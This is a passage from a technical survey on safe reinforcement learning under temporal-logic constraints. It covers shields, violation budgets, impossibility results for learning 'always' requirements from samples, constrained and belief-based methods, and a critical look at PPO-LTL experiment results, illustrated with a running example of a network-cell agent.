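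Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, where the model needs only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. Leaving out the dots reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They learned the ghosts' behaviour from observation in small mazes, and looked ten steps ahead. These are the averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
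|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. Computing the shield for the largest maze took almost six hours on a single processor thread. In a simulated warehouse with forklifts, 16% of episodes succeeded without a shield, and 71% succeeded when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

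Sensor errors can also leave the shield uncertain about the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) reweights actions instead of blocking them. The shield multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that a faulty meter leaves a 60% chance that the count is 3, and that the unshielded agent would share with probability 90%. If sharing is then safe with probability 70% and holding is certain to be safe, the shielded agent shares with probability 86%. The correction is mild, but it is smooth, so a neural network can be trained through it.

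### Why a shield cannot allow every safe policy

For rules that must never fail, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this combination is impossible in general when the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is strictly between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has five states. A fair coin toss sends the agent into one of two situations, and in each it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to lead to a bad state. With a limit of 50%, a policy can take the bad action in either situation but not in both, because it would then always end badly.

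The shield observes only the situation that occurred, but whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never happened. If the shield allows the bad action in the first situation, it must block it in the second, which interferes with the policy that would have been safe there. The two situations are symmetric, so no choice avoids the problem.

Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that give up part of one property. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere, and intervenes once the risk taken along the observed path exceeds the limit. It allows every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it can't observe. It is always safe, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk.

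Between the two, they build a shield from logged decisions. A program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log and permits each decision if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the counterexample, the program would permit the bad action in whichever situation comes first in the log and block it in the other. The program can also extend the shield between episodes while the agent learns. Extending it mid-episode would let unsafe policies through, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own. The method's main weakness is that it needs many logged decisions.

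### A violation budget and learned probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around the impossibility by having the agent declare its plans for other situations, which a shield can't observe. At each step, the agent chooses an action and declares a violation budget for each possible next state, which limits the risk it may take from there. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, doesn't exceed the current budget. In the counterexample, the agent starts with a budget of 50% and can assign 100% to the first situation and 0% to the second. The average is 50%, so the shield allows it.

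Suppose the operators of the original cell, where "hold" is always followed by a good reading, tolerate a 5% chance of ever breaking the dip formula. The agent shares three times, each time assigning its whole risk budget to the case where the next reading is low. A low reading has probability 1/2, so each one doubles the budget, from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40%. After three low readings, the agent is at count 3, where sharing has a 50% risk, so it may share with probability 80%. If any of the three readings is good, the budget drops to zero, and from then on the agent holds whenever the count is 3. The total risk is 1/8 × 80% × 50% = 5%.

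After a violation, the budget is 100% and the shield allows every action, so operators who want to prevent the next dip would have to restart the automaton.

This calculation needs the probability of a low reading after "share", which the operators may not know. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate an interval of plausible values, and the shield uses the least favourable value in it. For example, suppose that 40 of 100 sampled readings after "share" were low, although the true probability is 1/2. The agent reaches count 3 with a budget of 5% and assigns none of it to later steps. A shield that uses the 40% estimate allows sharing with probability 12.5%, which gives a true risk of 6.25%, above the limit. The 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50.3%. A shield that uses the upper end allows sharing with probability 9.9%, which keeps the true risk just under 5%.

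Samples alone cannot show that something is impossible. If the agent holds 10,000 times without a low reading, the 95% interval for the probability of a low reading after "hold" still reaches up to about 0.04%. As long as that chance remains, no shield can enforce the dip formula over an unending run. The designer also has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If the minimum is 1%, 368 readings after "hold" with no low ones rule out a low reading at the 95% level.

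The main theorem is that if the learned intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows satisfies the formula with at least the required probability, both during training and afterwards. The designer chooses the confidence that the intervals are right, which was 95% in the experiments. A second theorem bounds the reward lost by using the shield compared with the best safe policy, and this loss shrinks as the intervals tighten. The bound can be very loose because one of its terms can grow exponentially with the size of the product of environment and automaton.

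The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid with coloured bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The shields with intervals met the required satisfaction probability throughout. A shield built from single estimates often gave more reward but frequently missed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. With few samples, the shields with intervals gave less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, these shields performed nearly as well as one that used the true probabilities. Each satisfaction rate comes from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, too few to distinguish 95% from 99%.

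A budget for the whole run lets the agent concentrate its risk, as the policy with the doubling budget does. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, build shields for formulas that can forbid this by nesting one probability inside another, such as "with probability at least 95%, the agent always stays in states from which the chance of never breaking the rule is at least 90%". The policy with the doubling budget fails this formula because a quarter of its runs reach count 2, where the risk of a violation is 20%. The shield in *SC2* labels each state with a truth value or a probability for every part of the formula, and it restricts the probabilities with which the agent may choose its actions.

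### Numbers and continuous actions

Most of these shields need a finite number of states and actions, so a designer has to divide measured quantities into steps. Coarser steps make the shield smaller but more restrictive. The water tank's abstraction uses one-litre steps, and its shield refuses to open the valve from 94 litres upwards. With five-litre steps, it would have to refuse from 85 litres upwards. The shield would track only the step and not the exact level, so it would have to allow for each second of inflow raising the level by a step. Three seconds could then take the level from the 85-to-90 step past 100.

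Koenighofer et al. list several ways to handle continuous systems. Brorholt et al. divide the state space into cells. For systems with nonlinear physics, Kochdumper et al. place a shield after the agent. The shield calculates which states the system could reach and changes an unsafe action to a safe one. Rodriguez et al. start from formulas whose basic statements can be about numbers, as in signal temporal logic (STL).

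An agent can lose less reward to a shield when its actions are continuous. Suppose the agent in the cell can lend any fraction of its spare capacity, earns that fraction as its reward, and never causes a low reading if it lends 40% or less. At count 3, the shield can lower the agent's choice to 40% instead of forcing it to hold. An agent that lends everything at counts 0 to 2 then earns 14.4/15, or 0.96 a second, compared with 0.93 under the original shield.

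### What the agent never gets to try

A shield that tolerates no risk can rule out good policies. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it sideways. They limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and riskiest route. With a limit of 0%, it learned to fly all the way around a building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a 0% limit.

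Jansen and colleagues suggest adjusting the shield during training. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ to allow more actions, then restores δ once the agent advances again. This reduces safety somewhat while the agent is stuck, and someone has to define what counts as progress.

Blocked actions also produce no data. If sharing at count 3 were harmless at night, neither the shielded agent in the cell nor its operators would ever find out, because the shield would block every attempt. The agent gains no experience of what the shield prevents, so it may not learn to avoid it. An agent that has learned to propose "share" at every step never breaks the dip requirement under the shield, but if the operators remove the shield, it goes back to breaking the requirement every 30 seconds on average.

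## What cannot be learned from samples, from 2017

As with the shields built from samples, no number of good readings proves that a low reading never follows "hold". The operators would also see a long run of good readings if holding failed once in a million seconds. Over an unending run, the agent's success depends on whether holding fails rarely or never.

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues describe an agent that must stay in a good state forever and has two actions. Either action may have a small chance of moving the agent out permanently. If one action never does this and the other does it once in a million steps, only the one that never does satisfies the formula. An estimate wrong by one in a million can therefore lead the agent to a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0 when another would satisfy it with probability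 1.

With discounted rewards, the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model always performs nearly as well as the best policy for the real environment. Littman and colleagues showed that with LTL, some environments require a perfectly accurate model to guarantee this.

### Never and almost never in the cell

Suppose that each reading after "hold" is low with probability ε, independently of the others. As in the earlier case of one in ten, any ε above 0 means that every policy eventually breaks the dip requirement. This is the outcome for an agent that always holds:

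| ε | Average time to the first violation | Chance of a violation in 100 readings | Probability of satisfying the dip formula forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 32,000 years | 1 in 10 billion | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 years | 1 in a million | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3 hours | 0.9% | 0 |

No finite log is enough to distinguish the first row from all the others. If ε is one in 100,000, the agent still has a 90% chance of seeing 10,000 good readings in a row.

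The last column is also a poor guide for learning. When ε is above 0, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so every policy is optimal. At ε = 0.01, the agent that always shares breaks the rule every 30 seconds and the agent that always holds breaks it every three years, but they rank equally under the formula.

The difficulty vanishes over an episode of 100 readings. The chance of a violation changes smoothly with ε, so a small error in the estimate causes a small error in the result. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that translation into rewards is also simple here. The designer gives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the trace satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise.

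### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues wanted to keep the temporal operators without fixing an episode length. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), an operator expires with a small fixed probability at each step, so "always good" means "good until the operator expires". GLTL has no "next" operator, so the designer has to add the count of lows to the state and require that the agent never reach the violated state.

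If the operator has a 1% chance of expiring each second, it lasts 100 seconds on average. Always holding then satisfies the dip requirement with probability 1 at ε = 0 and 0.999999 at ε = 0.01, so the jump is gone. Always sharing satisfies it with probability 24%. This matches what always sharing earned under the reward with two discount factors, because expiry works much like discounting.

GLTL also handles a case in which penalties can fail. An agent can reach its goal by one route that passes through a single bad state, or by a second route that avoids bad states unless, with probability p, it traps the agent in one forever. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is right for every p below 1. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, any penalty above 0.16 for each step in a bad state makes the agent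 choose the second route at p = 10%. At p = 30% no penalty does, because a 30% risk of being penalised forever outweighs one certain penalty. The GLTL formula "no bad state until the goal" favours the second route in both cases.

The drawback is that the verdict depends on the expiry rate. With an average expiry time of 100 seconds, an agent that breaks the dip requirement once a day scores 99.9%.

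### Two environments that look the same

In 2021, two groups independently proved impossibility theorems for this problem, both using the standard of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Under this standard, the designer chooses a tolerance and an allowed failure probability δ. The algorithm must produce a policy within the tolerance of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on these two numbers and the size of the problem.

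*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula can be learned from samples with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps always decides whether the formula holds. "No four lows in a row in the first 100 readings" meets this condition, but the dip formula doesn't.

Their proof uses two environments in which the agent starts in a state g and must eventually reach a state h. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the actions swap roles. Repeating the right action eventually reaches h with probability 1, but the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in until it leaves g. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching h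 in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both.

The chance that N samples contain no exit from g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. It follows that the algorithm needs at least

**N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)**

samples. For δ = 5%, this is 230 samples if p is 1% and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, which can be as small as one likes, so no number of samples is enough for every environment. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at will.

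To extend the proof to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating pattern of readings whose verdict could be changed by later readings at any point. Good readings forever satisfy the dip formula, but four lows after any number of good readings would violate it. They give g and h good readings and put four lows on the way to the dead end, so choosing the right action means solving the original problem again. They prove that every formula without a fixed deadline has such a pattern.

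Suppose the agent in the cell can also borrow capacity from a neighbouring cell, which protects throughput as well as holding does. One of these two actions has a fault that causes a four-second outage once in a million seconds, and the agent does not know which. To satisfy the dip formula forever, the agent must avoid the faulty action, but the first sign of the fault is already a violation. If the fault caused only one low reading, the agent could hold until the first such reading and then borrow forever. The three-reading allowance makes learning possible in that case only because failures come one at a time.

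Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm. As p fell from 10% to 0.1%, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a weaker impossibility result, covering one simple safety formula. They also showed that, when a specification is translated into rewards, they can construct an environment for any reward machine and discount factor in which the reward favours the wrong policy. As with the steady policy and the gamble, a route that is sure to succeed but slow enough earns less than a quick, risky one. This is why the reward schemes since 2014 are right only in the limit.

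### One extra fact about the environment

The theorems assume that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several facts that restore a guarantee if the learner knows them, including the smallest nonzero transition probability, the set of possible transitions, and how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a fact of the last kind, the recurrence time. Under any fixed policy, the agent eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. The recurrence time is the number of steps within which the agent very probably visits every state in that group twice, under whichever policy takes longest. Their algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as certain to succeed, so the agent tries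 it. The algorithm stops when the current policy can no longer reach such an action within the recurrence time.

The number of samples required is polynomial but can be very large. In one example, a grid with 12 product states and four actions, the agent must keep visiting two places and avoid a trap. The formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a satisfaction probability within 30 percentage points of the best. The run took about 40 minutes. The researchers never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy and suspect that far fewer samples would be enough.

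The assumption is harder to meet in the cell. If ε is 0, the recurrence time at the 95% level is under two minutes. If ε is 0.01, it is 9.6 years, because an agent that always holds takes that long to break the rule with 95% probability. An engineer who gives a recurrence time of two minutes is therefore assuming that holding never fails.

Perez and colleagues also bound the recurrence time using the smallest transition probability, but for the cell at ε = 0.01 their bound is about 12,000 years. Knowing that minimum is more useful for deciding whether a transition exists, as in the shields that use probability intervals. Those shields needed only 368 good readings with a minimum of 1%, but with a minimum of one in a million, the agent has to hold for 43 days. The minimum has to come from knowledge of the equipment because it cannot be learned from samples.

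### Small regret, or right in the end

A PAC guarantee concerns the final policy, whereas *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) bounds the regret accumulated during learning. Regret is the sum, over all episodes so far, of the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy in use. The algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the average gap shrinks to zero. If the regret were exactly that square root, the average gap would be one percentage point after 10,000 episodes.

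In each episode, the algorithm computes an interval for every transition probability, follows the policy that is best under the most favourable values in those intervals, and restarts when a deadline passes. This works for formulas of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states". Other formulas reduce to this form once the possible transitions are known, but learning which transitions are possible requires, as before, a known minimum probability.

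Regret also compares the agent only with the best achievable policy. Majumdar and colleagues note that when the best satisfaction probability is 0, every algorithm has zero regret. In the cell, an agent that always shares therefore has zero regret if ε is above 0.

Other researchers dropped the deadline and required only that the policy eventually become optimal. Average reward suits this goal. A machine that gives a reward of 1 every second until the dip requirement fails, and 0 afterwards, has an expected long-run average equal to the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues proved that this approach works for every safety formula of their simple type. They also proved that no machine that takes only the propositions as input works for "b infinitely often", because the agent could satisfy the formula while making b ever rarer, which would lower its average reward.

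Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, solved this with a machine that also reads states and actions. It gives a reward of 1 only while the agent follows one of a list of fixed routines that satisfy the formula. They then learn the policy by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. This showed that an algorithm can converge to an optimal policy for every LTL formula without extra knowledge, which Alur and colleagues had left as an open question. They acknowledge that the algorithm can't do so in bounded time.

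Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that discount factors don't show when the policy becomes optimal, and that an algorithm with small regret can still choose bad policies infinitely often. Their algorithm guesses the unknown smallest transition probability. At stage k, it assumes this probability is 1/2ᵏ and uses the same number as its tolerance and its allowed chance of failure. Eventually the guess is low enough, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best. From then on, each stage returns an exactly optimal policy unless it fails. Because the chances of failure add up to a finite number, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

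This is a stronger result than convergence, but the algorithm cannot detect that it has reached this point. The guess is low enough from stage 20 if the smallest probability is one in a million, but only from stage 30 if it is one in a billion, and the operators wouldn't know which case they were in.

Palasamudram and colleagues argue that goal-reaching tasks are enough. They use the same reduction as planners with a known model, in which the agent has to reach a state from which success is certain. In the cell, counts 0 to 3 are all such states if ε is 0, but none of them are if ε is above 0. The reduction therefore depends on whether ε is 0, which no finite sample can settle.

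### What an engineer should conclude about "always"

An unbounded "always" is a claim about how the equipment works, and test data alone can't establish it. If the network reserves capacity in a way that makes a low reading after "hold" impossible, the engineer can state this as an assumption and use a shield. Without such a reason, it is safer to assume that ε is above 0 and to specify a period and a tolerated risk, such as "no more than three lows in a row for a year, with probability 99%". The LTL formula for this would have millions of terms, but a program can run the dip automaton for that many readings.

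The period should match the agent's time in service. At ε = 0.01, an agent that always holds fails a 100-second test once in a million attempts, but it has about a 27% chance of breaking the rule within a year.

With a time limit, samples become useful again. The 10,000 good readings were too few for a shield over an unending run, because ε could still be 0.04%, but they are enough here if failures are independent. Even at that ε, an agent that always holds would then have less than a one-in-a-million chance of four lows in a row within a year. If a single failure can last four seconds, the same log is compatible with a violation every 45 minutes. The log contains no failures, so the engineer has to learn how long they last from some other source.

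## Limits on violations during training, from 2021

Operators who accept some risk of violations have to decide what to limit. A shield built on a correct model ensures that no run ever breaks the dip requirement. A probability limit caps the chance that an episode, a run of fixed length, breaks it. An expected limit only caps the average number of violations or their average cost. Most constrained reinforcement learning uses expected limits. The usual model, which *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) defines formally, is an MDP with a second function, which gives each step a cost, and a limit on the expected total cost.

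Suppose that in the cell a violation costs 1 and returns the automaton to count 0, and that the operators allow an average of one violation per 100 seconds. The agent spends one second in 15 at count 3. If it shares there with probability x, half of those attempts produce a fourth low, so there are x/30 violations per second on average. The limit of 0.01 per second therefore allows x to be as high as 0.3, which raises the average reward from 14/15 (0.933) to 14.3/15 (0.953).

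Another policy has the same average reward and the same average number of violations. The agent splits its time into runs of 100 seconds, always shares in three runs out of ten, and follows the strict rule in the other seven:

| Policy | Reward per second | Violations per 100 seconds | Runs of 100 seconds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold at count 3 | 0.933 | 0 | 0% |
| Share at count 3 with probability 0.3 | 0.953 | about 1 | 63% |
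| Always share in three runs out of ten | 0.953 | about 1 | 29% |
| Always share | 1 | about 3.3 | 97% |

An expected limit can't distinguish the two middle policies. A 30% limit on the probability of a violation per run allows the one that concentrates its violations and rules out the other. But this limit, like the violation budget, doesn't account for anything after a run's first violation.

A small limit on the expected number of violations also limits the probability of any violation, because the chance of at least one is never larger than the expected number. If the operators allow an expected 0.05 violations per run, each run has at least a 95% chance of containing none. A limit of one expected violation per run would still allow a violation in every run.

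### A set probability from the first episode

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, limited risk during training without guaranteeing that each episode is safe. Their agent sees which nearby states are unsafe and estimates transition probabilities from experience. It computes each action's risk of leading to an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming the worst possible choices afterwards, and rules out actions whose risk reaches a threshold. At first it can take only the safest action, but it gains more freedom in states it has visited often. The share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe state fell from 36.48% to 0% on a slippery grid and from 52.69% to 10.77% in Pac-Man. The risk estimates can be wrong early on. On the slippery grid, for example, the agent initially assumes that every move succeeds.

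Aksaray and colleagues obtained a guarantee that holds from the first episode. They use formulas with deadlines, as in metric temporal logic, so every episode has a fixed length. Their product MDP includes the time left as well as the automaton's state, because an agent with an unfinished task has time to explore early in the episode but not near the end.

For every action, the designer must know in advance which next states are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε. The exact probabilities can remain unknown. The method also assumes that no single step takes the agent more than one step further from completing the task.

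Under these assumptions, a failed move costs at most two steps, one for the move itself and one to make up the lost ground. An agent that is d steps from completion with k steps left can therefore afford (k − d)/2 failures, rounded down to a whole number m. If it heads straight for completion, its chance of success is at least

**Σ (k choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, m.**

For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the agent is four steps from completion. With six steps left, it can fail once and still finish, and the formula gives a probability of 88.6%. With five steps left, it cannot fail at all, and the formula gives 59%. Before training, a program removes every action that could lead to a state where this probability is below the required level. If the requirement is 70%, the agent may explore only while every possible next state meets it. When no action remains, the agent heads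 for completion.

In the simulation, a drone on an 8 × 8 grid had to collect a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base within 62 steps, while earning rewards for flying over certain areas. The required probability of completing the task was 70%. The drone completed it in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes, including the first. With ordinary Q-learning and a reward for completing the task, the drone succeeded in 35.8% of the same number of episodes, because it failed so often early on.

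When the designers cautiously assumed that moves failed up to 20% of the time instead of the true 10%, the drone succeeded in 99% of episodes, but its average reward fell from 194 to 131.

The guarantee applies to a relaxed version of the formula, in which the time windows can stretch provided the whole task still fits into the episode. This may be acceptable for a delivery, but not for the dip requirement, because stretching the recovery window from three readings to four would allow four low readings in a row.

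Lin, Koochakzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Probabilistic Spatio-Temporal Constraints with Time Windows*, removed the relaxation. They point out that the 2021 method can't handle requirements such as "always stay in a region", which are the closest match to the dip formula. Their method needs a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. It works backwards from the end of the episode, where every run has either satisfied or violated the formula. For each earlier state, it computes the highest probability of satisfying the formula that can be guaranteed under the least favourable transition probabilities the bounds allow. It then removes every action that could lead to a state whose guaranteed probability is too low.

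Their rule is based on the worst possible next state, however unlikely it is. In the original cell, sharing at count 3 could lead to a violation, so the method blocks it regardless of the probability the operators require. The method therefore behaves like the shield and leaves the tolerated risk unused.

If a reading after "hold" is low one time in ten, the method becomes much more restrictive. Suppose the operators want a 100-second run to meet the dip requirement with 80% probability. At count 3, both actions could cause a violation, so the method removes both and switches to the safest policy for the rest of the episode. The agent shares until it first gets three lows in a row, which takes 14 seconds on average, and then holds until the end. Its chance of meeting the requirement is about 89%.

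Lin and colleagues therefore offer a second version that splits the episode into segments, each with its own required probability, so that the agent can explore again in later segments. With four segments, an overall requirement of 90% means about 97.4% for each. Both versions met a 90% requirement over a million training episodes on a 6 × 6 grid where moves failed 3% of the time, which was also the assumed limit. The single-segment version succeeded in 91.6% of episodes with an average reward of 21, and the four-segment version succeeded in 98% with an average reward of 50.

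### Satisfaction first, cost second

A designer who doesn't want to choose a tolerated risk can ask for the best-performing policy among those with the highest possible probability of satisfying the specification. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, solved this problem for full LTL in unknown environments.

The paper gives an example in which costs alone favor the right choice only if the designer assigns a lower cost to failure than to success. A computer has to send a packet without interference. On one route, a spy reads every packet and passes it on. On the other, a thief steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives untouched. The thief's route is the right choice because the spy's route is never safe. Suppose that every step after delivery costs R and every step after a theft costs S. The long-run average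 cost is R on the spy's route and pS + (1 − p)R on the thief's, so the agent prefers the thief's route only if S is smaller than R. With the formula "always safe" as a constraint, only the thief's route qualifies, whatever the costs.

The algorithm needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. It first samples enough to learn which transitions exist. It then finds the groups of product states in which the agent can satisfy the formula forever, computes the lowest-cost policy inside each group, and plans a route that maximizes the probability of reaching one of them, using cost to break ties. The theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to make the result nearly optimal in both probability and cost.

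In a Pac-Man test, the theory required about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the groups, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. As with eventual discounting, the policies can be very slow. A robot that must keep walking between an office and a coffee room forever may take exponentially long to make one round trip. Voloshin and colleagues suggest adding deadlines to the formula or penalising slow returns.

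In the original cell, the highest satisfaction probability is 1, so the constraint rules out any sharing at count 3. If holding can fail, all policies again tie at probability 0. The cost doesn't break the tie because the objective counts only runs that satisfy the formula, so the operators would have to set a time limit here too.

### When the agent can't see the state

With a faulty throughput meter, the agent has only a probability for each possible count, as in the example of the shield that reweights actions. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021) apply the constraint to these beliefs in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Their formulas use the usual temporal operators to combine inequalities such as "the believed probability of a violation is below 5%".

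For example, suppose the meter reports one low reading in ten as good and makes no other errors. Starting from a known count of 0, the agent shares three times and sees low, good, low. A "good" report after sharing is wrong with probability 1/11 (9.1%), so the agent believes it is at count 3 with that probability and at count 1 otherwise. If it shares again, the chance of a violation is 4.5%. But if the next report is low, the agent's estimate of the probability that a violation has happened rises to 9.1%, which breaks the 5% constraint. The agent must therefore hold, even though the risk of sharing is below 5%.

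Wang and colleagues' algorithm learns two sets of estimates, one for reward and one for the probability of satisfying the formula. It allows only actions whose estimated satisfaction probability is 1, apart from a small share of random exploratory actions, which can break the constraint during training. They prove that the estimates converge but report no experiments. The constraint also depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. If the meter misses more low readings than the agent assumes, the beliefs can satisfy the formula while customers lose service.

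*Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) covers formulas with deadlines in fully and partly observed environments. It adds clocks to the automaton and combines the automaton's state and clock readings with the environment. Listing all the resulting combinations in advance can take too much computation, so the simulations update the automaton and clocks as the agent acts.

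### PPO-LTL: a multiplier that learns the fine

A limit on expected violations doesn't require removing actions. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. *ILCL* (2025) does this for temporal rules it first infers from demonstrations, and spreads the penalty for a violation over the steps that led to it. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that the designer writes. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network policy and limits how far each update can change it.

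In PPO-LTL, a program translates each rule into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton that runs alongside the agent. Whenever an automaton detects a violation, it emits a cost, with larger costs for more serious rules. Rules about reaching a goal keep producing costs until the agent reaches it. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the cost, and after each update the multiplier λ changes:

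**λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))**

Here J is the measured cost, d is the limit and α is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks when it doesn't.

In the cell, the multiplier λ acts as the fine, with a break-even value of 2. When λ is below 2, the agent always shares and causes 0.033 violations a second, so λ rises. When λ is above 2, the agent causes no violations, so λ falls. Because λ rises 2.33 times as fast as it falls, the agent shares at count 3 in about 30% of the updates, which meets the limit on average. However, a policy saved at a given moment may be the one that always shares. A PPO agent changes its policy gradually and may settle between the two policies.

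The limit doesn't hold during training. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.01, λ takes about 8,600 updates to reach 2, and until then the agent's best policy is to always share.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training gets near a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier no longer help. The distance from that point doesn't shrink to zero with more training, and the bound for the multiplier includes the largest amount by which any policy could miss the limit. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that the final policy meets the limit.

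They tested the method in two simulators, with three random seeds for each result. In Zones, a robot moves among coloured areas under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The figures after ± show the spread between seeds:

| Method in Zones | Reward | Wall-hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.05 | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.07 | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% |
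| PPO with a cost limit but no LTL | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% |
| PPO with a shield | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% |

According to the abstract, PPO-LTL can "consistently reduce safety violations", but plain PPO hit walls least often. The differences between PPO and PPO-LTL are smaller than the spread, so three seeds are too few to show which is better. The temporal rules also aren't about hitting walls, and the results don't include a count of rule violations for each method. The only such figure is a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO with a cost limit but no LTL, and there is no PPO-LTL figure to compare it with. The multipliers ended at 0.0048 and 0.0018, so by the end of training a violation hardly affected the agent's objective.

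The robot hit walls three times as often with the shield as without it, so the shield can't have had a correct model of the walls. The result therefore doesn't contradict the guarantees for shields built on a correct model.

CARLA is a driving simulator. There the rules covered collisions, leaving the road and crossing lane markings:

| Method in CARLA | Collision rate | Route completed | Number of collisions |
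|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3 ± 0.8% | 8.0 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7 ± 10.7% | 154.3 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6 ± 3.7% | 10.0 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 7.2 ± 3.6% | 164.3 |
| Collision cost only, no temporal rules | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 26.9 ± 29.7% | 9.3 |

The clearest gain is in route completion, where PPO-LTL with a limit of 0.1 consistently did far better than plain PPO, though it still drove less than a quarter of the route. The variant without temporal rules had a slightly higher average, but its spread was larger than that average. The temporal rules may therefore have made training more reliable, but three seeds are too few to be sure.

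The collision results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues highlight that the stricter limit cut the collision rate by 45%, but the spread is nearly as large as the difference. The same agent had 154 collisions, against 8 for plain PPO. They cite the shielded agent's 164 collisions as evidence of reckless driving but don't mention that their own agent had nearly as many. They define the rate as collisions per step, yet plain PPO's 8 collisions in episodes of about 4,000 steps would give a rate of 0.002, not the reported 0.262, so the two columns must use different counts.

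The stricter agent also missed its limit, with a cost of 0.25 against a limit of 0.02. The looser one met its limit of 0.1, with a cost of 0.08. In separate runs, a limit of 0.05 gave a collision rate of 0.273 ± 0.199, worse than either, and removing the collision rule gave 0.159 ± 0.027. A designer therefore can't rely on a tighter limit to produce a safer driver, at least after the 100,000 training steps used here. The method adds only about 4% to training time in Zones and 1% in CARLA.

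### Whether a limit on violations is still safety

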